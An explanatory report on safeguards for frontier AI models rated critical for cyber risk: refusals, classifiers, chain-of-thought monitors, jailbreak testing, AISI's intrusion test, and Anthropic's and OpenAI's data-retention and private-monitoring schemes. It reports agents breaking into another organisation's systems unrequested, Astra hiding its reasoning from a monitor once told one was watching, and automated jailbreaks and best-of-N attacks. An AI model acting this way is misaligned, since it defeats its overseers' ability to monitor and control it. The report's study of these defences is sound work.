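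Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Its capability gain is zero because criminals can already buy this as a service. The Forum says such a jailbreak may still be harmful and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 of the scale until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

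## OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, its first model rated Critical for cyber risk

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model it rated Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity. Anyone who got past all of Astra's safeguards would get more help with cyberattacks than earlier OpenAI models could give, so the company strengthened those safeguards before the release.

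### What the Critical threshold means

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

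OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 models High, one level below Critical. They could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but in the company's tests they could not complete a whole attack alone. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen its protections, confirmed the rating on 1 September, and began releasing Astra two days later.

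Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and operating system. The experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in both. Astra took 29 hours to write a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

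Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

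The security company Irregular found a similar jump in ability when it set the models 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and OpenAI adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also fewer than the "many" systems in the first condition. OpenAI may therefore have given Astra the rating slightly early, which would be the safer mistake because the rating requires stronger protections.

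### Refusals and checks during use

OpenAI had first combined safeguards in this way to prevent biological misuse. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks in a web browser, and used refusal training, automated monitors and account enforcement to guard against its use for biological weapons. It used similar protections for GPT-5 that August. AISI reported weaknesses in both products for OpenAI to fix. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

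After improving the classifiers for GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on Astra's own refusals. It also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter set of rules, under which Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work the standard rules allow. OpenAI applies the stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk, so it can be more cautious with them without refusing the same requests from everyone else.

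For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail together.

While Astra is in use, a fast classifier looks for messages related to biological, chemical or cyber risks and passes them to a slower model. The slower model categorises each answer under OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's activations, as it did with GPT-5.6. If these classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a separate check decides whether to block it.

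For users without special approval, these checks also block some dual-use work, such as large-scale searches for flaws or combining several exploits into one attack. OpenAI found that the slower model performed about as well as the one it had used with GPT-5.5, so most of Astra's added resistance seems to come from its own refusals.

A separate monitor looks for harmful actions that no user requested. OpenAI had reason to worry about such actions because its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during an earlier hacking test, although Astra was not involved. The monitor checks Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the text the model writes while reasoning). It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while Astra works, so it may intervene only after some harm has occurred.

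The chain of thought can also be misleading. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor detected far fewer of the successful attacks. Some of those attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions detected every one. An attacker who uses a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals could likewise tell it to hide its reasoning.

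OpenAI says this monitoring complies with its zero data retention agreements, although the company cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some API requests lack an identifier linking them to earlier ones. The monitor can check these requests individually, but it cannot combine them into a sequence or pause the work automatically.

### Suspicious accounts and approved defenders

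When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may run more thorough automated checks on it and sometimes have staff review it. It can then monitor the account more closely, apply the stricter rules, ask the user to apply for approved access, or suspend or ban the account. It may also act against dual-use work that forms a worrying pattern, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can block one customer without cutting off the whole business.

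Approved defenders get wider access through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. OpenAI planned to open the programme in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations. Individual members must turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue, the less restricted setting. This security makes it harder for criminals to take over an approved account.

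In OpenAI's tests, access to Daybreak Blue raised the share of tasks Astra completed from 2.4% to 92% for writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised break-in tests. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. The programme therefore gives defenders much of what they need but keeps some restrictions.

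### The effect on ordinary users

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the general version of Astra can check code for security problems but refuses more advanced work, such as writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unrequested actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review it and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

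SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. SecureBio selected the requests, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into refusals.

### Jailbreak tests

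OpenAI tested the complete system, including its classifiers, with old jailbreaks, variations on them and an automated search for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new jailbreaks that made Astra help write exploits. OpenAI said it had put fixes in place and was still testing them against altered attacks. It did not describe the fixes or say whether any of the new jailbreaks was universal.

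One part of Astra's automated testing used about 200,000 GPU hours, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI may still have tested Astra as thoroughly, because the figure excludes the rest of the testing and the computing used by the attacking models, and does not reflect improvements in the search methods.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system. OpenAI told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users do not get. It asked them to look for jailbreaks that got past the safeguards and left the model able to do the forbidden work well. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

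OpenAI did not report how many hours these organisations spent, so their result is hard to compare with the thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5. It also reported no jailbreak tests of Astra by AISI. A failed attempt by AISI would have been stronger evidence, because its testers had already jailbroken GPT-5.6, and Astra's safeguards build on that model's.

OpenAI also tested Astra's refusals without the other safeguards. Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the high score is some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks.

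The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost some of this resistance. OpenAI released it in November 2026 and also rated it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the model's system card, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company responded by adjusting the model's refusals for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says partly made up for the loss. It also planned that, at launch, the model would refuse fewer cybersecurity requests only for a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. Developers therefore have to test each new version, even if it closely resembles the last one.

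### The UK AI Security Institute's network test

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff or AI defenders were trying to stop them. The test therefore shows the attack capability that OpenAI's safeguards must contain, but it doesn't measure how well those safeguards work.

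The simulation, called Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research. The models started without any passwords for the network and had to take administrative control of the company's research systems. Unlike earlier AISI simulations, this one contained no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the simulation and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

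| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed theories about the network's defences, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had given them only the goal. This behaviour closely matches the second condition for the Critical level, so the test supports OpenAI's rating more strongly than Irregular's results did.

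A setup error made the test easier by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. But the models might do better with a larger budget or a person guiding them, and AISI believes their abilities probably exceed what it observed.

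The low cost makes it especially important to stop a jailbreak quickly. Suppose an attacker spends $100,000 finding a jailbreak that lets Astra work this well. If the attacker uses it against 100 networks, the search adds $1,000 to the cost of each attack, but if OpenAI blocks it after two, the search adds $50,000. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours, which gives a monitor some time to detect the attack, but Anthropic needed up to two weeks to detect the espionage campaign of 2025.

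### How the design compares with Anthropic's

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to stop ordinary users from getting help with writing exploits. Anthropic also gives Fable 5 a wide safety margin for every user, while OpenAI relies more on adjusting its limits to the account. OpenAI's approach can spare lower-risk users some unnecessary refusals, but it works only if OpenAI identifies the risky accounts, and an attacker with a new account may have no suspicious history.

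To give defenders fuller access, Anthropic offers approved organisations a separate product, Mythos 5. OpenAI instead loosens Astra's restrictions for approved users, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Both individuals and organisations can apply to OpenAI's programme, so it could reach more defenders, but every approved account is also a possible target for theft. OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's approach by limiting the loosest settings of GPT-6.2 Astra to a smaller group.

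OpenAI's misuse monitor blocks a flagged answer, whereas Anthropic passes a flagged Fable 5 request to a less capable model. A false alarm can therefore disrupt an Astra user's work more, particularly if it interrupts a long task. OpenAI encourages security professionals whose work triggers the safeguards to apply for approved access, but that does not help someone who needs an answer before OpenAI processes the application.

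## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for customer data

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that all prompts to these models and all their responses must be kept for 30 days. The rule also covers businesses that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic says it needs the data to find attacks that span many requests. Many businesses could not use the models on these terms, and OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. In September, Anthropic began to exempt eligible customers while it built a system that can leave the data with them.

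### What the rule covers

The rule applies to every model Anthropic designates as covered. In November 2026 these were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Customers can still use other Claude models, including the Opus series, under their existing terms.

The rule affects organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which use Claude through the API, Claude Code or a cloud reseller and had expected nobody to store their text after the model answered. Nothing changed for companies whose staff use the ordinary Claude chat application, or for consumers, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans.

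Even for these organisations, Anthropic could already keep exchanges that its safety systems flagged. The new rule extends retention to unflagged exchanges, which make up almost all of an ordinary company's use.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that the rule overrides their existing zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements and that they cannot opt out. However, a ZDR customer can limit the rule's reach by turning on retention for a single workspace, an area of its account for a team or project, while its other workspaces keep ZDR, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Until it does, the API rejects its requests to Fable 5. A bank could use Fable 5 to write code for its public website and an older model to read client files, but it would then do some of its most valuable work without the best model.

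Where the data goes depends on how the customer reaches the model.

| Route | Who handles the retained data | Where the customer turns retention on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, including Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Each workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, according to Anthropic | Bedrock settings |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | Google Cloud settings |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Each Azure subscription |

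The entry for Bedrock is disputed. Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS, Amazon's cloud. But Amazon told customers in its launch announcement, quoted on the forum mirror Hacker Neus, that their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary" once they opted in. A company that chose Bedrock to keep its data with a supplier it had already vetted would need to know which statement is correct.

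### Who can read the data, and when Anthropic deletes it

Automated systems scan the stored text for signs of harm. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. Only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys and receive records of who has looked at their data.

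Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep it or a safety system has flagged it. Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers from a flagged session for up to two years.

Anthropic has changed how it describes this exception. In June, the help page exempted data that was "part of a safety investigation". A later version exempts data that automated systems have flagged. An investigation suggests that a person has looked at the case and found reason to continue, whereas an automated flag needs no human decision. Anthropic's list of covered models still uses the earlier wording.

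The difference matters because most flags for rare kinds of misuse are wrong. If a law firm sends a million harmless requests a year and the safety systems wrongly flag one in 1,000, Anthropic could keep 1,000 of the firm's exchanges from each year for up to two years, and its reviewers could read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that Anthropic decides at its own discretion what to flag and has not published the criteria.

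Anthropic says it will not train models on the data without permission. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* adds that the company has ruled out any use unrelated to safety. That leaves some room for interpretation, because Anthropic classes distillation as a safety risk, and detecting it also protects the company's business.

For technical details, JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* refers customers to an Anthropic white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Anthropic says the paper covers the threat model for the retained data and the privacy controls around it.

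### Why Anthropic wants the data

Anthropic's help page gives two main examples of misuse that a single request may not reveal. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. The other is a long campaign of espionage or data extortion, such as the two Anthropic found on Claude.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the weaker argument for storing full conversations. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR), so a count of blocked requests would reveal an account that triggered the classifiers 300 times in an hour. The conversation text is more useful if the model itself refuses the attempts without triggering a classifier, or if the attacker spreads them over several accounts, because an analyst can search it for closely similar prompts.

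Stored text is most valuable for fixing defences after a jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic's rapid-response method requires an example of each new jailbreak. A successful jailbreak is one that the real-time classifiers missed, so a provider that deletes every unflagged exchange deletes the examples it most needs. It can still get some examples from bug bounties and public forums, but probably not those that skilled attackers keep secret.

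A company can also use stored data to find out what happened while a safeguard was off. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's commentary, describes how Anthropic used stored conversations to investigate the 11-month gap in the biological weapons classifiers on its contractors' platforms. The setting that caused the gap had also turned off the record of classifier flags, so Anthropic had another model, Sonnet 5, search the stored transcripts. Excluding red-teaming, Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If Anthropic had kept the contractors' conversations for only 30 days, it could have searched about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, assuming steady use.

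For ordinary business customers, the strongest argument for retention may be that it helps protect them. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them. According to rud.is, Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Help Net Security explains that a stolen key "produces requests that look ordinary one at a time". A change in pattern is easier to recognise, such as a hospital's key suddenly being used at night to scan foreign networks.

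Stolen keys also help explain why Anthropic would want to monitor ZDR customers at all. It already stored the conversations of consumers and many businesses, so the rule extended storage only to organisations it had approved for ZDR. Although a spy is unlikely to apply for such an agreement, a criminal can steal an approved organisation's key, an employee can misuse it, and a customer can send harmful requests through a product the organisation has built on Claude. The rule's benefit depends on how often these things happen, and Anthropic has not published a figure.

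Most publicly documented misuse also involved models that the rule doesn't cover. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. WDBO, a US radio station, noted one exception, a distillation campaign that used the newer class. Anthropic justifies the rule as a precaution, because a successful attack with a more capable model could do more damage. However, when an organisation moves its confidential work to Opus under zero data retention, this monitoring no longer covers that work.

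Storing the data achieves little unless Anthropic analyses it. Anthropic also monitors its own use of its models, and rud.is reports that one of its monitors checked only 0.2% of one category of this internal traffic. All the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models occurred in that category. Customer traffic goes through different systems, but those systems will also miss attacks in any data they store without examining.

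### Whether 30 days is long enough

Anthropic assumed in 2025 that the most worrying biological weapons projects would take weeks or months and require dozens of questions. It relied on similar reasoning in August 2026, when it judged that the gap in its contractors' safeguards had probably done little harm. A 30-day retention period would cover all of a three-week project but only a quarter of a four-month one.

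How much this weakens detection depends on how quickly the attacker asks questions. Take again a monitor that starts by assuming that one user in 10,000 is an attacker and doubles the odds with each suspicious request. If the attacker sends one every g days, the store contains about 30/g of them, and

odds of an attacker = (1/9,999) × 2^(30/g).

The table rounds 30/g to a whole number and shows how long the attacker would need to ask 60 questions.

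| Time between requests | Requests in the store | Estimated chance that the user is an attacker | Time to ask 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | over 99.9% | 2 months |
| 2 days | 15 | 77% | 4 months |
| 3 days | 10 | 9% | 6 months |
| 1 week | 4 | 0.2% | 14 months |

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how an attacker can avoid detection by working slowly, and how much longer the project then takes. At one question a week, a two-month project takes more than a year. Someone who saves up questions and asks them all in one day does not benefit from the 30-day limit, because all the questions are in the stored data at the same time.

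The 30-day limit is also less restrictive than it appears. Anthropic can store a session for two years if it is flagged even once, which lets analysts compare it with later requests. Anthropic could also keep a numerical suspicion score after deleting the text.

The 30-day period fits cyberattacks better. It would have covered the whole 2025 espionage campaign, from the first confirmed attacks to the last bans. Two criminals in Anthropic's September report used stolen keys for no more than about a month. Anthropic would lose the earliest requests from a longer operation, which may be the ones that show how the attacker got in.

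The 30-day period also matches the setting that Anthropic's console labels "standard", and OpenAI removes ordinary API data from its logs after the same time. Anthropic extended this period to customers who had previously been exempt. A 90-day rule would let Anthropic catch slower projects but would triple the amount of text exposed to a breach.

### What the rule costs customers

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 almost immediately. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* cites a 10 June Reuters report, based on an article in The Verge, that the company had limited access while its lawyers studied the new terms. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Microsoft worried that staff would share confidential information with the model. Free Press Journal reported that the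 block applied to the model menu in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where other Claude models remained available. At the same time, Microsoft was selling customers access to Fable 5 through its Foundry service.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had also been unable to adopt the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Keeping the questions private serves a public purpose, because a leaked question can end up in a model's training data and make later scores meaningless.

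After talking to customers, Anthropic acknowledged some of these difficulties in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic explained that a business which lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts with them. The business must also check that the new supplier meets its internal rules for storage and audits. This can take a large bank a long time, and the bank must finish before anyone uses the model for work involving client data.

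Many firms also have rules about who may see certain material, including privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to review it, but Anthropic's reviewers may not. Help Net Security concluded that customers objected to who would review their data, not to the review itself.

Some customers supported the rule, including Databricks, which helps businesses manage and analyse data. Its endorsement appeared on the original help page, reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so the endorsement does not show how common that view was.

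Any store of sensitive text can also be breached. If a company sends 10,000 requests a day, a 30-day store holds 300,000 of its exchanges at any time. Those might include unreleased source code, merger plans and descriptions of unfixed security flaws. Automatic deletion limits what an intruder can take on any one day, but an intruder who stays for months can copy new material as it arrives. Under ZDR, an intruder would find no archive to copy.

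### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Keeping a promise to delete data after 30 days also depends on the courts, as OpenAI's customers learned in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers and authors had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan point out in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws gave people a right to erase. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she refused within days, saying it was too early to decide whether the demand was proportionate.

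According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI would normally have removed deleted chats and API data from its systems within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had not stored the ZDR customers' text.

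OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts. In October it said that it still held some data from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it was not handing the data over at that time.

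The order lasted 136 days. If it had applied to a customer with 10,000 requests a day and 30-day retention, the number of stored exchanges would have grown from 300,000 to about 1.66 million.

The court also made OpenAI disclose some of its logs. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s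 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The case involves two risks for a business. A court can stop a provider from deleting data on schedule, and it can make the provider hand over data it holds. Either can happen even if the business is not a party to the lawsuit. Removing names may protect an individual user but do little for a company whose product plans are recognisable from the text. Anthropic's rule explicitly allows longer storage where the law requires it, and Anthropic cannot promise otherwise.

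The case also shows some limits to that risk. The broad duty lasted less than five months, the parties agreed on exemptions for European data, and the plaintiffs received the conversations under court-supervised privacy protections. Maatman and colleagues read the rulings as evidence that judges will narrow a broad order once a company documents the order's costs and privacy effects. A company that has promised its clients confidentiality may still find those protections inadequate, since it would have no control over the negotiations.

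### What EU data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. A secret formula or a piece of source code is not personal data unless it also identifies someone, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad. The regulation also does not prohibit a company from storing personal data for 30 days.

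A company needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for storing personal data. It must collect no more data than that purpose requires, keep the data no longer than necessary, protect it, and tell people how it is used. Sensitive categories, such as health data, need an additional justification. People can ask a company to erase their data, but this right has exceptions, including one for legal claims.

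Preventing cyberattacks is a recognised reason for processing personal data, and a fixed deletion date helps show that storage is limited. Anthropic would find it harder to justify storing everything if it could detect the same attacks with less data, for example by keeping short summaries. Storing a wrongly flagged conversation for two years is harder to justify than storing every conversation for 30 days, unless somebody checks the flags and deletes the conversations that were flagged by mistake.

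The GDPR also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a hospital uses Claude to summarise patient letters, the hospital is normally the controller and Anthropic the processor, and the two need a contract that sets out what the processor may do. If Anthropic keeps the letters to protect the public from misuse of its models, it may be pursuing a purpose of its own. That could make it a controller for that use, and it would then need a separate legal basis. This is one reason customers' lawyers could not treat the rule as a minor technical change.

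European customers also need safeguards, such as approved contract terms, to send personal data outside the EU. The longer that data stays on foreign servers, the more opportunity foreign courts have to demand it. The exemption for European logs in the OpenAI case suggests that conflicts between EU privacy rules and foreign court orders can be resolved, but it came after the order to preserve data had been in force for more than four months.

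US health-privacy rules are more accommodating of data retention. Anthropic's "HIPAA-ready" API service, named after the law that sets those rules, relies on encryption, access controls and audit records, and does not always require immediate deletion. Some regulated organisations can therefore accept stored data if they have enough control over it.

### The cost of acting alone

In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The company still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

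OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not adopt a similar rule. On 19 August, less than a week after Anthropic published the report, OpenAI said it could offer its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, and previewed a system for detecting misuse under zero data retention (ZDR). A bank that objected to Anthropic's terms could now use OpenAI instead.

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might avoid a safeguard like this even if it thinks the whole industry should adopt it. Two companies each earn 100 from business customers, including 20 from customers that insist on ZDR. If only one company requires retention, all of those customers move to the other. If both require it, half of them accept and the rest stop using such models. Each company also values the safety benefit of its own monitoring at 15. The table lists company A's total value first,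 then company B's.

| | B requires retention | B offers ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| A requires retention | 105, 105 | 95, 120 |
| A offers ZDR | 120, 95 | 100, 100 |

Both companies do better if both require retention than if neither does. But each can gain by offering ZDR whatever the other decides, so without an agreement or a law they are likely to end up with 100 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company would introduce the rule alone only if it valued its monitoring at more than the 20 in revenue it would lose. Anthropic's decision in June suggests that it valued the data highly.

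The public also benefits less if Anthropic acts alone, because a criminal with a choice of stolen keys can use one from a provider that does not monitor ZDR traffic. Anthropic would then lose customers while some of the attacks moved to another model.

Anthropic relaxed the rule less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement and less than three months after introducing it. Competition probably influenced the timing, but it cannot fully explain the change. Anthropic had developed its alternative with more than 100 customers, and that work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Those customers had their own reasons to object, and the rule would have excluded some of them even if every developer had adopted it.

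A law requiring every developer to retain data would remove the commercial disadvantage. It would not help a law firm that cannot let outsiders store its clients' documents, and it would create a separate archive of confidential text at each developer.

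## Monitoring without the provider holding the data: OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system that searches for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and began rolling it out in September. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. Both systems address the main objection to Anthropic's 30-day rule, which was that an outside company would store confidential material and its staff might read it. But they leave the AI companies with less evidence when an attack succeeds.

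### A request through OpenAI's system

Suppose a programmer at a bank with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement asks an OpenAI model to look for weaknesses in payment software. OpenAI's older safety systems check this exchange in isolation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an added step in which the bank keeps the prompt and answer on infrastructure it controls, and automated checks compare them with related exchanges. The checks look for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that continues after someone has told it to stop.

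If the checks find such a pattern, the bank receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the conversation. The bank can investigate using its own records, appeal against a decision, and choose to share text that supports its case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives beyond offering these appeals. A wrongly flagged bank may have to reveal some of the material it wanted to protect in order to show that the flag was a mistake.

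The September rollout happened as planned, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI has also produced the technical white paper it promised, and its developer documentation refers customers to it. By November OpenAI offered the system in two forms:

- With "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.
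- With "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

OpenAI can impose the second form on a customer by notifying it in writing that a particular model is no longer available to it under ZDR. OpenAI then keeps the encrypted logs instead. Under a third arrangement, Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep text that its classifiers have flagged and let staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore impose something close to Anthropic's rule on individual customers, although it must warn them first.

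The system is meant for businesses that use OpenAI's API. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that nothing changes for people on consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

### A request through Anthropic's system

Suppose the programmer sends the same request to Fable 5.2, and the bank has turned on every option in EFS. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check the exchange as usual. The system then writes an encrypted record to the bank's own cloud storage, such as an Amazon S3 account. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that this record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The bank controls the encryption keys, but the record is in a sealed format that its staff cannot read directly.

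The record stays there for 30 days. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, as saying that Anthropic software, run by the cloud service, would occasionally scan the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. The scans look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They can also reveal an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

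When a scan flags transcripts, it creates a file called a Safety Case. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the file lists the categories of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can load the file into its usual monitoring software, review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but not the text of the transcripts.

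The sealed format could make that review harder. A bank that keeps its own readable logs can look up a flagged conversation in them, but a reviewer without such logs would need another way to see what happened.

The cloud company operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, and the data stays within that company's environment, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* confirms that Amazon stores and processes the retained text and does not share it with the companies that make the models. This supports Anthropic's side of the earlier disagreement about whether Bedrock customers' data leaves Amazon.

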